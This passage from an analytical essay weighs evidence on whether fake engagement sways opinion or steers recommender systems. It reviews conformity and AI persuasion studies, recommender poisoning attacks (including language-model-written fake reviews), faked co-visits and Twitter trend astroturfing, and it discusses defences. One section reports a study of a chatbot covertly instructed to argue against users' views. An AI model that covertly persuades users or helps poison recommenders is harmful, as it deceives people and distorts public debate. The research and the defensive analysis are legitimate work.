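| Change.org petitions, second experiment | 59 signatures instead of 5 | Added 0.81 signatures instead of 0.47, not counting people who signed several of the petitions |
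| Petitions on a website built for research | More than a million signatures instead of fewer than 100 | 67% were willing to sign, instead of 62% |

The second Change.org experiment is the most useful for politics. For *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016), the researchers posted 400 similar petitions asking American states to tax the rich more. The opening signatures came from real supporters, but the researchers decided at random how many each petition got. They kept the number of signatures too low for any petition to enter the site's list of popular ones, so the only advantage a petition could have was the number itself.

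It took about 150 opening signatures to produce one more. If fake signatures cost as much as fake likes in retail shops, each extra real signature would cost between $1.50 and $3.75. StratCom's advertisements brought in presumably real likes for about 65 euro cents each. Signing a petition is a bigger step than liking a post, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that fake support is a cheap way to win real support.

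Van de Rijt and colleagues point out that their experiment isolated only one of several effects. A petition with more real supporters also gets passed on to more people, and a friend's signature probably influences people more than a stranger's. Fake accounts would struggle to reproduce either advantage unless they had built relationships with real users.

### Counts on unreliable news

A large count may also make people less careful about what they share. Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, using Fakey, a game that looks like a social media feed. About 8,600 players saw some 120,000 news articles, half from mainstream outlets and half from sources that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. Each article carried a random number presented as its count of likes and shares. Players could share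 the article, like it, skip it or ask for a fact check.

The higher the number, the more often players liked or shared unreliable articles and the less often they fact-checked them. When the researchers grouped the articles by the size of the number, the rank correlation was 0.97 for liking and sharing and −0.97 for fact-checking. For mainstream articles, the correlations were 0.66 and −0.62.

A rank correlation measures how consistently one thing rises with another, not by how much. If the sharing rate had risen from 10% to only 11% in even steps, the correlation would have been a perfect 1. The result is good evidence that the random numbers affected players' behaviour, but a correlation of 0.97 doesn't mean the effect was large.

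The game also differed from an ordinary feed. Players earned points for sharing mainstream news and checking unreliable news, so they had to guess which was which, and they may have taken a high number as a clue that an article came from a well-known outlet. Avram and colleagues note that the game also led players to expect false stories, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. The game recorded what players clicked, not whether they believed the articles, and people share many things that don't persuade them.

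### Misjudging the majority

None of these experiments measured whether a false count changes people's estimate of public opinion. This third effect could matter in politics even if false counts persuade no voters, since policymakers may mistake bought support for genuine support.

A like count is poor evidence of what most people think. It leaves out everyone who disagreed, scrolled past or never saw the post. If 40,000 American adults liked a post, they would be about 0.015% of the country's adults. But readers may not think about the people the count leaves out. They may also assume, as Avram and colleagues observe, that the likes reflect many independent judgements, even though one person may control all the accounts.

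Even when people see a majority, many don't follow it. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, participants had to say which of three lines matched another. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, participants gave it 37% of the time. When one other person answered correctly, this fell to 9%. A false consensus online may weaken in the same way, since real users can usually reply and disagree. Operators would then have a reason to harass dissenters into silence, as some researchers fear swarms will do.

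Unlike many political questions, Asch's line test had an obvious right answer, and people rely more on others when they are unsure. In a later experiment that van de Rijt reanalysed, participants guessed which of two urns a coloured ball had come from, with only the ball's colour as a weak clue. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants also guessed wrong. That is much more conformity than Asch found, but still too little for a false majority to sustain itself.

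### From approval to political belief

The music and comment experiments probably overstate how much fake engagement can sway committed voters. Participants in Music Lab had no long-standing loyalty to the songs, and downloading a bad one had no real consequences. People who have voted for the same party for thirty years have much stronger reasons to ignore an engagement count. The experiments are more relevant to unknown candidates in local elections and technical questions that have only just become political, because people have weaker existing loyalties there.

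The closest test in a real election concerns the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts in 2016. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of almost 1,500 American users to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. Strong Republicans were the most exposed, and users generally saw far more from news organisations and politicians than from the Russian accounts.

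Many of the people the operation reached therefore already agreed with much of what it posted, so it could do little to move their views further in its direction. But the study covered only one platform, and users may not have read the posts that appeared in their feeds. It was also not an experiment, and it could have missed a small effect on a few undecided voters. It measured exposure to the accounts' posts, not to false counts. A campaign that made other people's posts look more popular could reach users who never saw a post from its own accounts.

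### Why a conversation differs from a count

AI can change political opinions much more reliably by talking to people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

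A conversation with a debater moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and a conversation with an AI model moved it 4.6 points more than the debater did. The models also raised more money than professional canvassers. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI model increased it by about 21 pence.

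The models' advantage came from how much information they could supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

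A like count can suggest that a view is popular, but it can't give a reason for the view or answer an objection. AI agents that post short replies on social media would also lose the advantage the models got from writing long answers quickly. They might still match a skilled human writer at far lower cost, but that supports premise 4 more than it supports the idea that inflated numbers persuade people.

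PsyPost describes experiments in which a chat of about six minutes moved American voters' preferences by nearly four points out of 100, and even strong partisans shifted. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. These results weaken the argument that political opinions are fixed, but they provide much less evidence about how often people would have such conversations without being paid to take part.

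### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

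The researchers calculated how each approach would have changed a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The covert chatbot moved support by 1 percentage point, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of attitudes, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth as large as the open one.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of participants, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments, but their views didn't change any more than other participants' did. A passing mention, with a median of 54 words about the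 policy in a conversation, was probably too weak to persuade them.

Timing also exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when it was strongest. Among participants who had given the covert chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, its effect was nearly three times the overall average, although Velez and colleagues caution against treating that comparison as causal. Open persuasion also fades, and when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift faded in proportion, about 3 points would remain.

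An influence operation has even less control over its audience than the researchers did, because strangers can ignore its accounts. If one in a hundred people who see a fake persona's reply has a full conversation with it, and each conversation raises support by 21 points, average support among everyone who saw the reply would rise by only 0.21 points. The operator would do better to find people who want to talk, or to concentrate on a small group whose decisions matter.

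Fake engagement might help start those conversations, because people may be more willing to answer a persona with 5,000 followers than one with five. Fake followers would then be useful to a persuader even if they changed nobody's mind by themselves. Researchers could test this by giving otherwise identical personas different numbers of followers and recording how many people reply, how long they keep talking and whether their views change.

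### Hiding the counts

If false counts influence readers, platforms could stop showing counts. Avram and colleagues suggest studying this, but every article in their game carried a number, so they couldn't compare high numbers with none. Other experiments did include people who saw no counts. In Music Lab, these visitors spread their downloads more evenly and followed their own taste. In van de Rijt's seven choices, hiding the false lead would have prevented an early swing towards the weaker option, but would have made little difference to people's choices over the whole experiment.

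Hiding counts also removes useful information. As more visitors used Music Lab, the download counts became a better guide to which songs people liked when they chose independently. A newcomer with 48 unknown songs and only a few minutes was probably better off seeing the counts. In Fakey, high numbers also made players more likely to share mainstream news, so hiding the numbers might reduce the spread of reliable stories as well as false ones.

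Instagram began testing hidden like counts in several countries in 2019, and in 2021 it let users choose whether to see them. The company mainly wanted to relieve the pressure to collect likes. An optional setting is unlikely to stop manipulation, because the people most impressed by like counts may be the least likely to hide them.

Outside investigators need public counts too. View counts on Matryoshka's videos suddenly stopped rising, which helped expose the operation's fake engagement. Hiding counts from everyone would protect readers from false numbers, but it would also shield operators from scrutiny unless the platform gave researchers access to the data.

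Delaying the public counts on new posts may be a better compromise. If platforms checked for spam before showing the counts, as YouTube does with channel owners' subscriber statistics, buyers couldn't use fake likes to impress readers during the first hours. Platforms could also show broad ranges, such as "more than 1,000", so that small purchases often wouldn't change what readers see. With either measure, fake engagement would still affect ranking unless the platform also ignored it there.

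### Doubt about real support

People who learn how cheap likes are may stop believing in genuine support. If readers assume half of all likes are fake, an honest campaign with 2,000 likes seems to have 1,000 supporters. A dishonest rival can offset the readers' doubt by buying another 2,000 likes for about $20 to $50 at retail. General suspicion therefore harms the honest campaign more and gives it a reason to buy likes too.

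Opponents can also cite fake accounts as a reason to dismiss real people. A company that wants to build a data centre, for example, could point to the Chinese bots that amplified complaints and ignore the residents who object. Cyabra's estimate for the debate about Russian drones over Poland implies that 78% of the profiles were real, so a reader who dismissed the whole debate as artificial would have misjudged more profiles than one who assumed they were all real.

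More suspicion would help only if people could direct it at the right things. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. People may be no better at judging which likes are fake, since they have less information. A warning that "bots are everywhere" doesn't help them tell bought likes from real ones. A platform can check the accounts that liked a particular post, remove the fake likes and publish how many it removed, which would show readers how much real support was left.

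## Whether fake engagement steers recommender systems

Fake engagement can push a topic up a list that simply counts activity, and researchers have caught people doing this on a large scale. There is much less evidence that it steers personalised feeds, where each user sees a different selection. Experiments suggest it can steer them when the fake accounts resemble real users, but researchers have tested few of these attacks on live platforms. The recommender half of premise 5 is therefore true of some rankings, and AI may make it true of more of them.

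### How a feed is ranked

X publishes code for its "For You" feed. The description X released with the 15 May update sets out three main steps (X, 2026).

1. The system gathers candidates. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches everyone else's posts. It turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
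2. A neural network based on the Grok language model estimates how likely this user is to take each of 15 actions on each post. Most are welcome, such as liking, replying or following the author, but they also include muting, blocking and reporting.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. Muting, blocking and reporting have negative weights.

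Filters remove old and duplicate posts before the scoring, and spam after it. Another step lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

X doesn't appear to have published the weights that determine how much a reply counts compared with a like, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. If a like had a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a report −50, a post that a reader has a 4% chance of liking, a 1% chance of replying to and a 0.05% chance of reporting would score 0.04 + 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.065. An angrier post with chances of 6%, 2% and 0.3% would score only 0.01 because the higher chance of a report outweighs the higher chances of a like and a reply.

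All these numbers are predictions about one reader. Bought likes therefore raise a post's score only if they change what the network predicts real readers will do.

### Where false engagement can enter

Fake engagement could affect a recommender system in five places.

- Engagement counts may be among the system's inputs. X's May update added a step that fetches them for each candidate post, but the description doesn't explain how they affect the ranking.
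- The system learns from records of what users did. If fake accounts produced many of those records, it may learn to predict what fake accounts do. Researchers call this data poisoning, which means feeding false examples to a learning system so that it learns what the attacker wants.
- Many systems infer that two posts are similar because the same people engaged with both, or that two people are similar because they engaged with the same posts. Fake accounts can create false links of either kind.
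- Lists of trending topics look for sudden bursts of activity, which a group of fake accounts can easily produce.
- A platform knows little about a new post, so it may show it to a small trial audience and extend its reach if enough of them respond. Fake accounts can distort the result of the trial.

### The same likes in two rankings

Suppose a reader who likes gardening opens an app that has four posts to show. One is political, and someone has bought 1,000 likes for it in addition to its 100 real ones.

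A simple popularity ranking counts likes. A simple personalised ranking weights each like between 0 and 1 by how similar the past likes of the person who gave it are to the reader's. The bought likes come from accounts whose histories have almost nothing in common with the reader's, so each gets a weight of 0.001.

| Post | Real likes | Average weight of a real like | Popularity score | Personalised score |
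|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening guide | 300 | 0.20 | 300 | 60 |
| Recipe | 500 | 0.06 | 500 | 30 |
| Football clip | 900 | 0.02 | 900 | 18 |
| Political post before the purchase | 100 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Political post after the purchase | 100 | 0.05 | 1,100 | 6 |

The purchase moves the political post from last place to first in the popularity ranking. In the personalised ranking, the post's score rises from 5 to 6, but it stays last.

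Bought likes count for more if the fake accounts have histories like the reader's. If each had a weight of 0.10, the same 1,000 likes would add 100 points and put the post first, though just over 550 would be enough. But the buyer would need a different set of accounts for each audience, since accounts that resemble gardeners don't resemble football fans.

X's network doesn't compare users this simply, but it does learn from their engagement histories. Likes from accounts that behave unlike any real user therefore probably affect its predictions about real users less than likes from believable accounts do.

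### What a false start can buy

Fake accounts have another chance to steer recommendations when a platform tests posts on a trial audience. Suppose the platform keeps promoting a post as long as at least 5% of its viewers like it. Real viewers like this post only 2% of the time, but someone buys 10,000 views and 1,000 likes for it, so its rate starts at 10%. After *n* real views the rate is (1,000 + 0.02*n*) / (10,000 + *n*), so it falls below 5% and the platform stops promoting the post after about 16,700 real views.

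The purchased likes brought a temporary audience. At retail prices they would cost $10 to $25, while StratCom's advertisements brought in a similar number of views for about €10. So even when buying likes works, it may be no cheaper than advertising.

Fake engagement is worth much more if real viewers like the post 6% of the time, because the like rate then never falls below 5% and the platform keeps promoting the post without further purchases. It is therefore most useful for posts that people would have liked but might never have seen. In this example, fake engagement can't replace demand, as the sceptics argue, but it can determine which of many appealing posts gets the chance to find an audience.

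### Followers who never respond

Bought followers can reduce a post's reach. Suppose an account has 1,000 real followers, and 5% of them like a typical post. If its owner buys 9,000 followers who never respond, a typical post still gets 50 likes, but from only 0.5% of the account's followers. A platform that tested each new post on 200 of those followers would get about one like instead of ten, and might then show the post to fewer people.

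The owner could restore the old rate by buying 450 likes for every post, which would cost about $4.50 to $11 per post at retail prices. Sellers benefit because a customer who has bought followers then has a reason to keep buying likes.

The damage depends on the system's design. If the platform counts only followers who saw the post, fake accounts that never open the app do no harm. X's system makes a separate prediction for each reader, so silent followers shouldn't directly lower the prediction for a real one. They also bring little benefit, because a follow makes an author's posts candidates for the follower's own feed, and nobody reads a fake account's feed.

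### A hundred invented film fans

Researchers have studied attacks on recommender systems for more than twenty years. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) added 25 to 100 fake users to a dataset of about a million ratings that 7,463 people had given to 3,404 films on the website MovieLens. The fake users gave the top rating to 22 target films and rated all the other films to look normal. Fake users who rated each of these other films close to its real average were more effective.

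Lam and Riedl attacked two kinds of recommender. A "user-user" system predicts a person's rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes, while an "item-item" system predicts it from that person's own ratings of similar films. Lam and Riedl measured how far the predicted ratings of the 22 target films moved on the five-point scale, and how many of those films appeared in the average user's top 40. They chose 40 because half of all MovieLens searches for recommendations ended within the first 40 films.

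| With 100 of the more effective fakes | User-user | Item-item |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in predicted rating | 1.30 points | 0.47 points |
| Target films in the average top 40, before | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Target films in the average top 40, after | About 11.5 | About 0.5 |

The user-user system was far more vulnerable than the item-item system, which bases each user's predictions on that user's own ratings. Fake users can't change those ratings, only which films the system treats as similar.

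Fake users could also push films down. When the same 100 fake users gave the target films the lowest rating instead of the highest, the films' appearances in the top 40 fell by 75% on the user-user system and 71% on the item-item system. But when cruder fake users gave the lowest rating on the item-item system, it recommended the films more often than before. Lam and Riedl couldn't fully explain this, but it suggests that an attacker who doesn't understand a system may help a rival by mistake.

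The site's operator might not have noticed the attacks, because none of them increased the average prediction error by more than 0.023 points. The increase was small because the fakes changed little except the ratings of 22 films.

The fakes were only 1.3% of all users but supplied about a quarter of all ratings, because each rated every film on the site, while the average real user had rated 134. The attack was therefore less efficient than it looks from the number of accounts. Lam and Riedl hadn't tried to hide the fakes, and a simple check for accounts that had rated thousands of films would have exposed them.

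### An attack on live websites

Most later work also used stored data. An important exception is *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), in which Yang, Gong and Cai manipulated the recommendations of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

They targeted lists such as "people who viewed this also viewed". According to an earlier publication by Google, YouTube measured the similarity of two videos by dividing the number of times people had watched both in one session by the product of their view counts. This favours obscure videos. Suppose people have watched a video together with a hit 500 times, and the hit has 100,000 views. An obscure video with 1,000 views needs only six joint viewings to count as more similar to the first video, because 6/1,000 is more than 500/100,000. YouTube partly corrected for this by leaving out videos with very few views.

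The researchers had a program open pairs of pages one after the other, so that the websites would record false joint visits. One computer produced about 2,400 false visits to YouTube every 12 hours. After three weeks, the 20 videos they were promoting appeared in the recommendations beside an average of more than 200 other videos each. More than half of their attempts succeeded. The recommendation lists took one or two days to change.

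The attack also worked on the other sites, but less well. On average, a promoted restaurant appeared beside more than 20 others on Yelp, and a promoted profile gained about 15 appearances on LinkedIn. A smaller share of attempts succeeded on eBay. The site strongly favoured visits by registered users, so the researchers had to create accounts. eBay also didn't show how often people had viewed an item, so they had to guess which items would be easiest to attack.

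This is the best evidence that fake engagement could steer a real recommender, since the researchers didn't need any inside knowledge. But they measured only whether a video appeared in a list of recommendations. Each promoted video appeared beside videos with more than 600,000 combined views, but most of those views came before the attack, and nobody counted how many later viewers noticed or clicked on the recommendation. The experiment is also about ten years old, and recommender systems have changed a great deal since.

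### Plausible users written by language models

Later researchers treated the design of fake users as an optimisation problem. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) attacked recommenders that represent users and items as a graph. In certain scenarios, when 1% of users were fake, the system recommended a target item to 580 times as many real users as before. The share of users this represents depends on the starting point. If the system had recommended the item to one user in 10,000, the attack would bring it to about 6% of users.

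*Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) distinguishes three ways to construct fake users. The oldest, which Lam and Riedl used, follows simple rules. The second adjusts the fake users' behaviour mathematically, step by step, to increase the target item's exposure. The third trains a neural network to generate the behaviour.

Attackers can give fake users written reviews and personal attributes as well as ratings. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, describe a system that uses language models to write product reviews to go with fake ratings. Earlier attacks also included reviews, but these were so poor that they made the fake users less effective and easier to spot. The new system uses several cooperating AI components to improve the reviews, and it outperformed earlier attacks on several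 real datasets. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) generates personal attributes for fake users because more recommenders now use them.

This research connects premise 5 to premise 4. In the gardening example, crude bought likes failed because the accounts behind them did not resemble any real user. If today's cheap likes have little effect on personalised feeds, operators have a reason to pay for better accounts, and AI makes those accounts cheaper.

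*The Like Trap* (2026) shows how a feed can amplify a small manipulation. The attacker knows a user's biography and publishes a set of posts designed to appeal to that user. Once the user likes one, the feed shows more of them, and each further like increases their share of the feed. Eventually the feed also recommends the attacker's less relevant posts. The attacker needs no fake likes, because the victim's own likes are enough. However, the victim in these experiments was an AI agent playing a person. A real person might get bored and stop liking the posts, which would end the amplification.

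### From public datasets to live platforms

Several differences make it hard to apply these results to a large social network.

The first is size, since 1% of users is 75 accounts on MovieLens but 20 million on a network with two billion users. Those 20 million would cost about €1.7 million at StratCom's price for Facebook accounts, and the platform would probably notice them. An attacker targeting a single community needs far fewer. If 10,000 people follow a local election, 100 fake accounts would be 1% of that audience and cost less than €10. Simulations may therefore be a better guide to small communities than to whole platforms.

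Real attackers also know less than many simulations assume. In "white-box" experiments, the attacker knows the recommender's structure, its parameters and every user's behaviour, which hardly anyone outside the company does. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) tries to make attacks designed for one recommender work on others, which would help an attacker who could test only on a copy. X has made such testing somewhat easier by publishing its code with a small trained model, although a small model may respond differently from the one that runs the feed.

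Tests on a stored dataset also can't measure how much an attack weakens over time, because the data stays the same. On a live platform, an attack should weaken as the system learns from real users ignoring posts they don't like and as fake accounts disappear.

Finally, almost all of these studies count recommendations rather than measure their effects on people. Someone may never watch a film in their top 40 recommendations, and a political video in a feed may simply annoy the viewer.

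### Fake trends on Twitter

The largest documented case of fake engagement steering a live ranking involves Twitter's list of trending topics. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) studied accounts that all posted the same keyword within a few minutes and then deleted their posts, usually within ten minutes. Most of the posts were random words from a Turkish dictionary, such as one that translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel".

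This worked because Twitter updated its list of trends every five minutes without checking whether the posts it had counted still existed. In 71% of the cases with exact times, the accounts had deleted all their posts before the keyword appeared on the list. Anyone who clicked on the trend found no trace of how it had started, and the customer could be the first to post about it.

Elmas and colleagues found 108,682 accounts that took part in these attacks between June 2015 and September 2019, promoting 19,485 different keywords. They estimated that 94.8% of attacks succeeded. The true rate may be lower, since they worked from a 1% sample of tweets and could have missed small attacks that failed. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up an average of 47.5% of Turkey's top five trends and about 20% of the top ten worldwide. The Turkish figure reached 68.4% four days before the rerun of Istanbul's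 mayoral election.

Fake trends usually reached the list about five minutes after their posts appeared, while other trends took a median of 63 minutes. Fake trends then stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends in the top ten.

The attacks needed few accounts. The smallest ones the researchers could reliably detect involved roughly 400 tweets, each from a different account. At StratCom's 2025 price, 400 X accounts would cost about €5. However, many of the accounts in the Turkish attacks belonged to real people whose passwords the attackers had obtained, and deleting the tweets quickly helped hide them from the owners.

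The attackers sold trends as a service. Of 6,566 keywords from 2019, about a third advertised illicit businesses, mostly betting websites, and 12% were about party politics. Another 19% were appeals to the government for things like jobs or pardons. One group of accounts promoted the main opposition party and the governing party 80 times each.

Reaching the list didn't guarantee public interest. A hashtag advertising a café attracted only the accounts that promoted it. But a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out", which the attackers also promoted, provoked a real public argument, and several academic studies later treated it as a spontaneous expression of public feeling. The attack may not have changed anyone's opinion of Syrian refugees, but it put a hostile slogan in front of millions of people and misled those trying to measure opinion.

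Elmas and colleagues reported the problem to Twitter in July 2019 and June 2020. The attacks were still going on in February 2021.

Like the popularity ranking in the example, the trends list counted recent activity regardless of whether the accounts had anything in common with the reader. The Turkish case is therefore strong evidence about such lists but weak evidence about personalised feeds. The repeated liking and unliking that Torres-Lugo and colleagues observed may have been a similar trick, but they didn't measure whether it affected rankings.

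### Romania's annulled election

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. In December the Constitutional Court annulled the result amid allegations of Russian interference. The public evidence doesn't establish that fake engagement can decide an election, though people often cite the case as proof that it can.

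Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that TikTok disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts run through a seller of fake engagement. The accounts posted comments in bulk to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. At StratCom's price for TikTok accounts, the network would cost about €2,000. But TikTok dated the activity to December 2024, after Georgescu had won the first round, so the network can't explain that victory unless it was also active earlier.

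The campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok's "For You" feed and found that it showed far more content about Georgescu than about his rival Elena Lasconi. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* points out that the difference could reflect manipulation or the behaviour of real users. If people watched Georgescu's videos to the end and shared them, a recommender would promote them even without fake accounts.

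The rerun in May 2025 suggests that much of the demand was real. Another hard-right nationalist, George Simion, led the first round, according to EU Law Radar, even though TikTok had assigned 120 experts to the Romanian elections by then. What voters saw in 2024 may still have influenced them, but Simion's lead is hard to attribute to the earlier network of fake accounts.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 under the Digital Services Act. They cover the risk that coordinated or automated accounts could exploit TikTok's recommender system. They also cover political advertising (ANSA, 2024). The Commission can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The inquiry had no deadline (Fortune, 2024).

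Almost two years later, the Commission's inquiry into TikTok had still not produced a result as of November 2026, according to Veridica's *Breaking Fake News*. In February a Commission spokesman called TikTok "extremely cooperative" (Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026)). In October the same spokesman said that the Commission was requesting a large amount of evidence from TikTok, and that other European elections might provide more (DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026)). The inquiry began after Romania sent classified documents about disinformation that bots had allegedly amplified.

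A separate case against TikTok has moved faster. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's recommender may break the law by repeatedly showing users similar harmful material. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) describes it as the first such finding about any social platform's recommender. The finding concerns how the recommender responds to real users, so it isn't evidence that fake accounts steered the feed in 2024.

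TikTok's records could largely settle whether fake engagement made its system recommend Georgescu's videos more often before the first round of Romania's election. The company could identify and remove the engagement that came from fake accounts, then calculate how often the system would have recommended the videos without it. Comparing that figure with the actual one would give a fair estimate of the fake engagement's effect on recommendations, though not of how many votes it changed.

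### Defences within ranking

A platform can stop fake accounts from affecting the ranking without removing them, for example by giving less weight to engagement from accounts it trusts less. If new accounts had a tenth of the normal weight in the popularity example, the 1,000 bought likes would count as 100, and the political post would stay last with a score of 200. Real new users would also have less influence.

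Trust can backfire if attackers can earn it. *Is Trust Robust?* tested five ways of adding trust to a recommender and found that they could reduce or increase the effect of an attack, depending on how the system calculated trust. For example, a system that trusts accounts whose past ratings agreed with other people's might also trust fake accounts that rate every film close to its average.

Delayed counting gives a platform time to check engagement before using it. Twitter could have stopped many of the Turkish attacks by recounting the posts before publishing the list, since the accounts had usually deleted them by then. The attackers could have left their posts up longer, but then the owners of hijacked accounts would have been more likely to notice. A longer delay would catch more fakes, but it would also keep news of an earthquake off the list when people most needed it, so delays suit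 video recommendations better than breaking news.

Robust training limits how much any one account can affect the system. If MovieLens had used at most 500 ratings from each account, it would have discarded 85% of the ratings from Lam and Riedl's fakes. Their recommender also reduced two users' influence on each other's recommendations if they had rated fewer than 50 of the same films. A fake with 500 randomly chosen ratings would share about 20 films with the average user, so it would have about 40% of its former influence. An attacker could get around this by rating the most popular films, but that would make the fakes' choices more alike and easier to detect.

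Some signals are also harder to fake than others. Yang, Gong and Cai avoided attacking recommendations based on purchases because they would have had to buy the products. Social networks rarely have purchase data, but they can give more weight to replies and shares from people with long histories and many real friends. Platforms can also publish less precise data. In a simulation by Yang, Gong and Cai, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced the effect of their attack by about 40%, because the attacker could no longer tell which items were easy targets.

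A platform can limit how much fake accounts distort the trial of a new post by choosing the audience itself and counting only that audience's reactions. If 1% of eligible accounts are fake, a random trial audience of 500 will include about five. Even if all five like the post, they raise its like rate by only about one percentage point, however many other accounts the buyer controls. To have a larger effect, an operator would need to control a large share of the accounts that the platform considers trustworthy. That means running thousands of believable accounts for months before using them, which AI agents make much cheaper.
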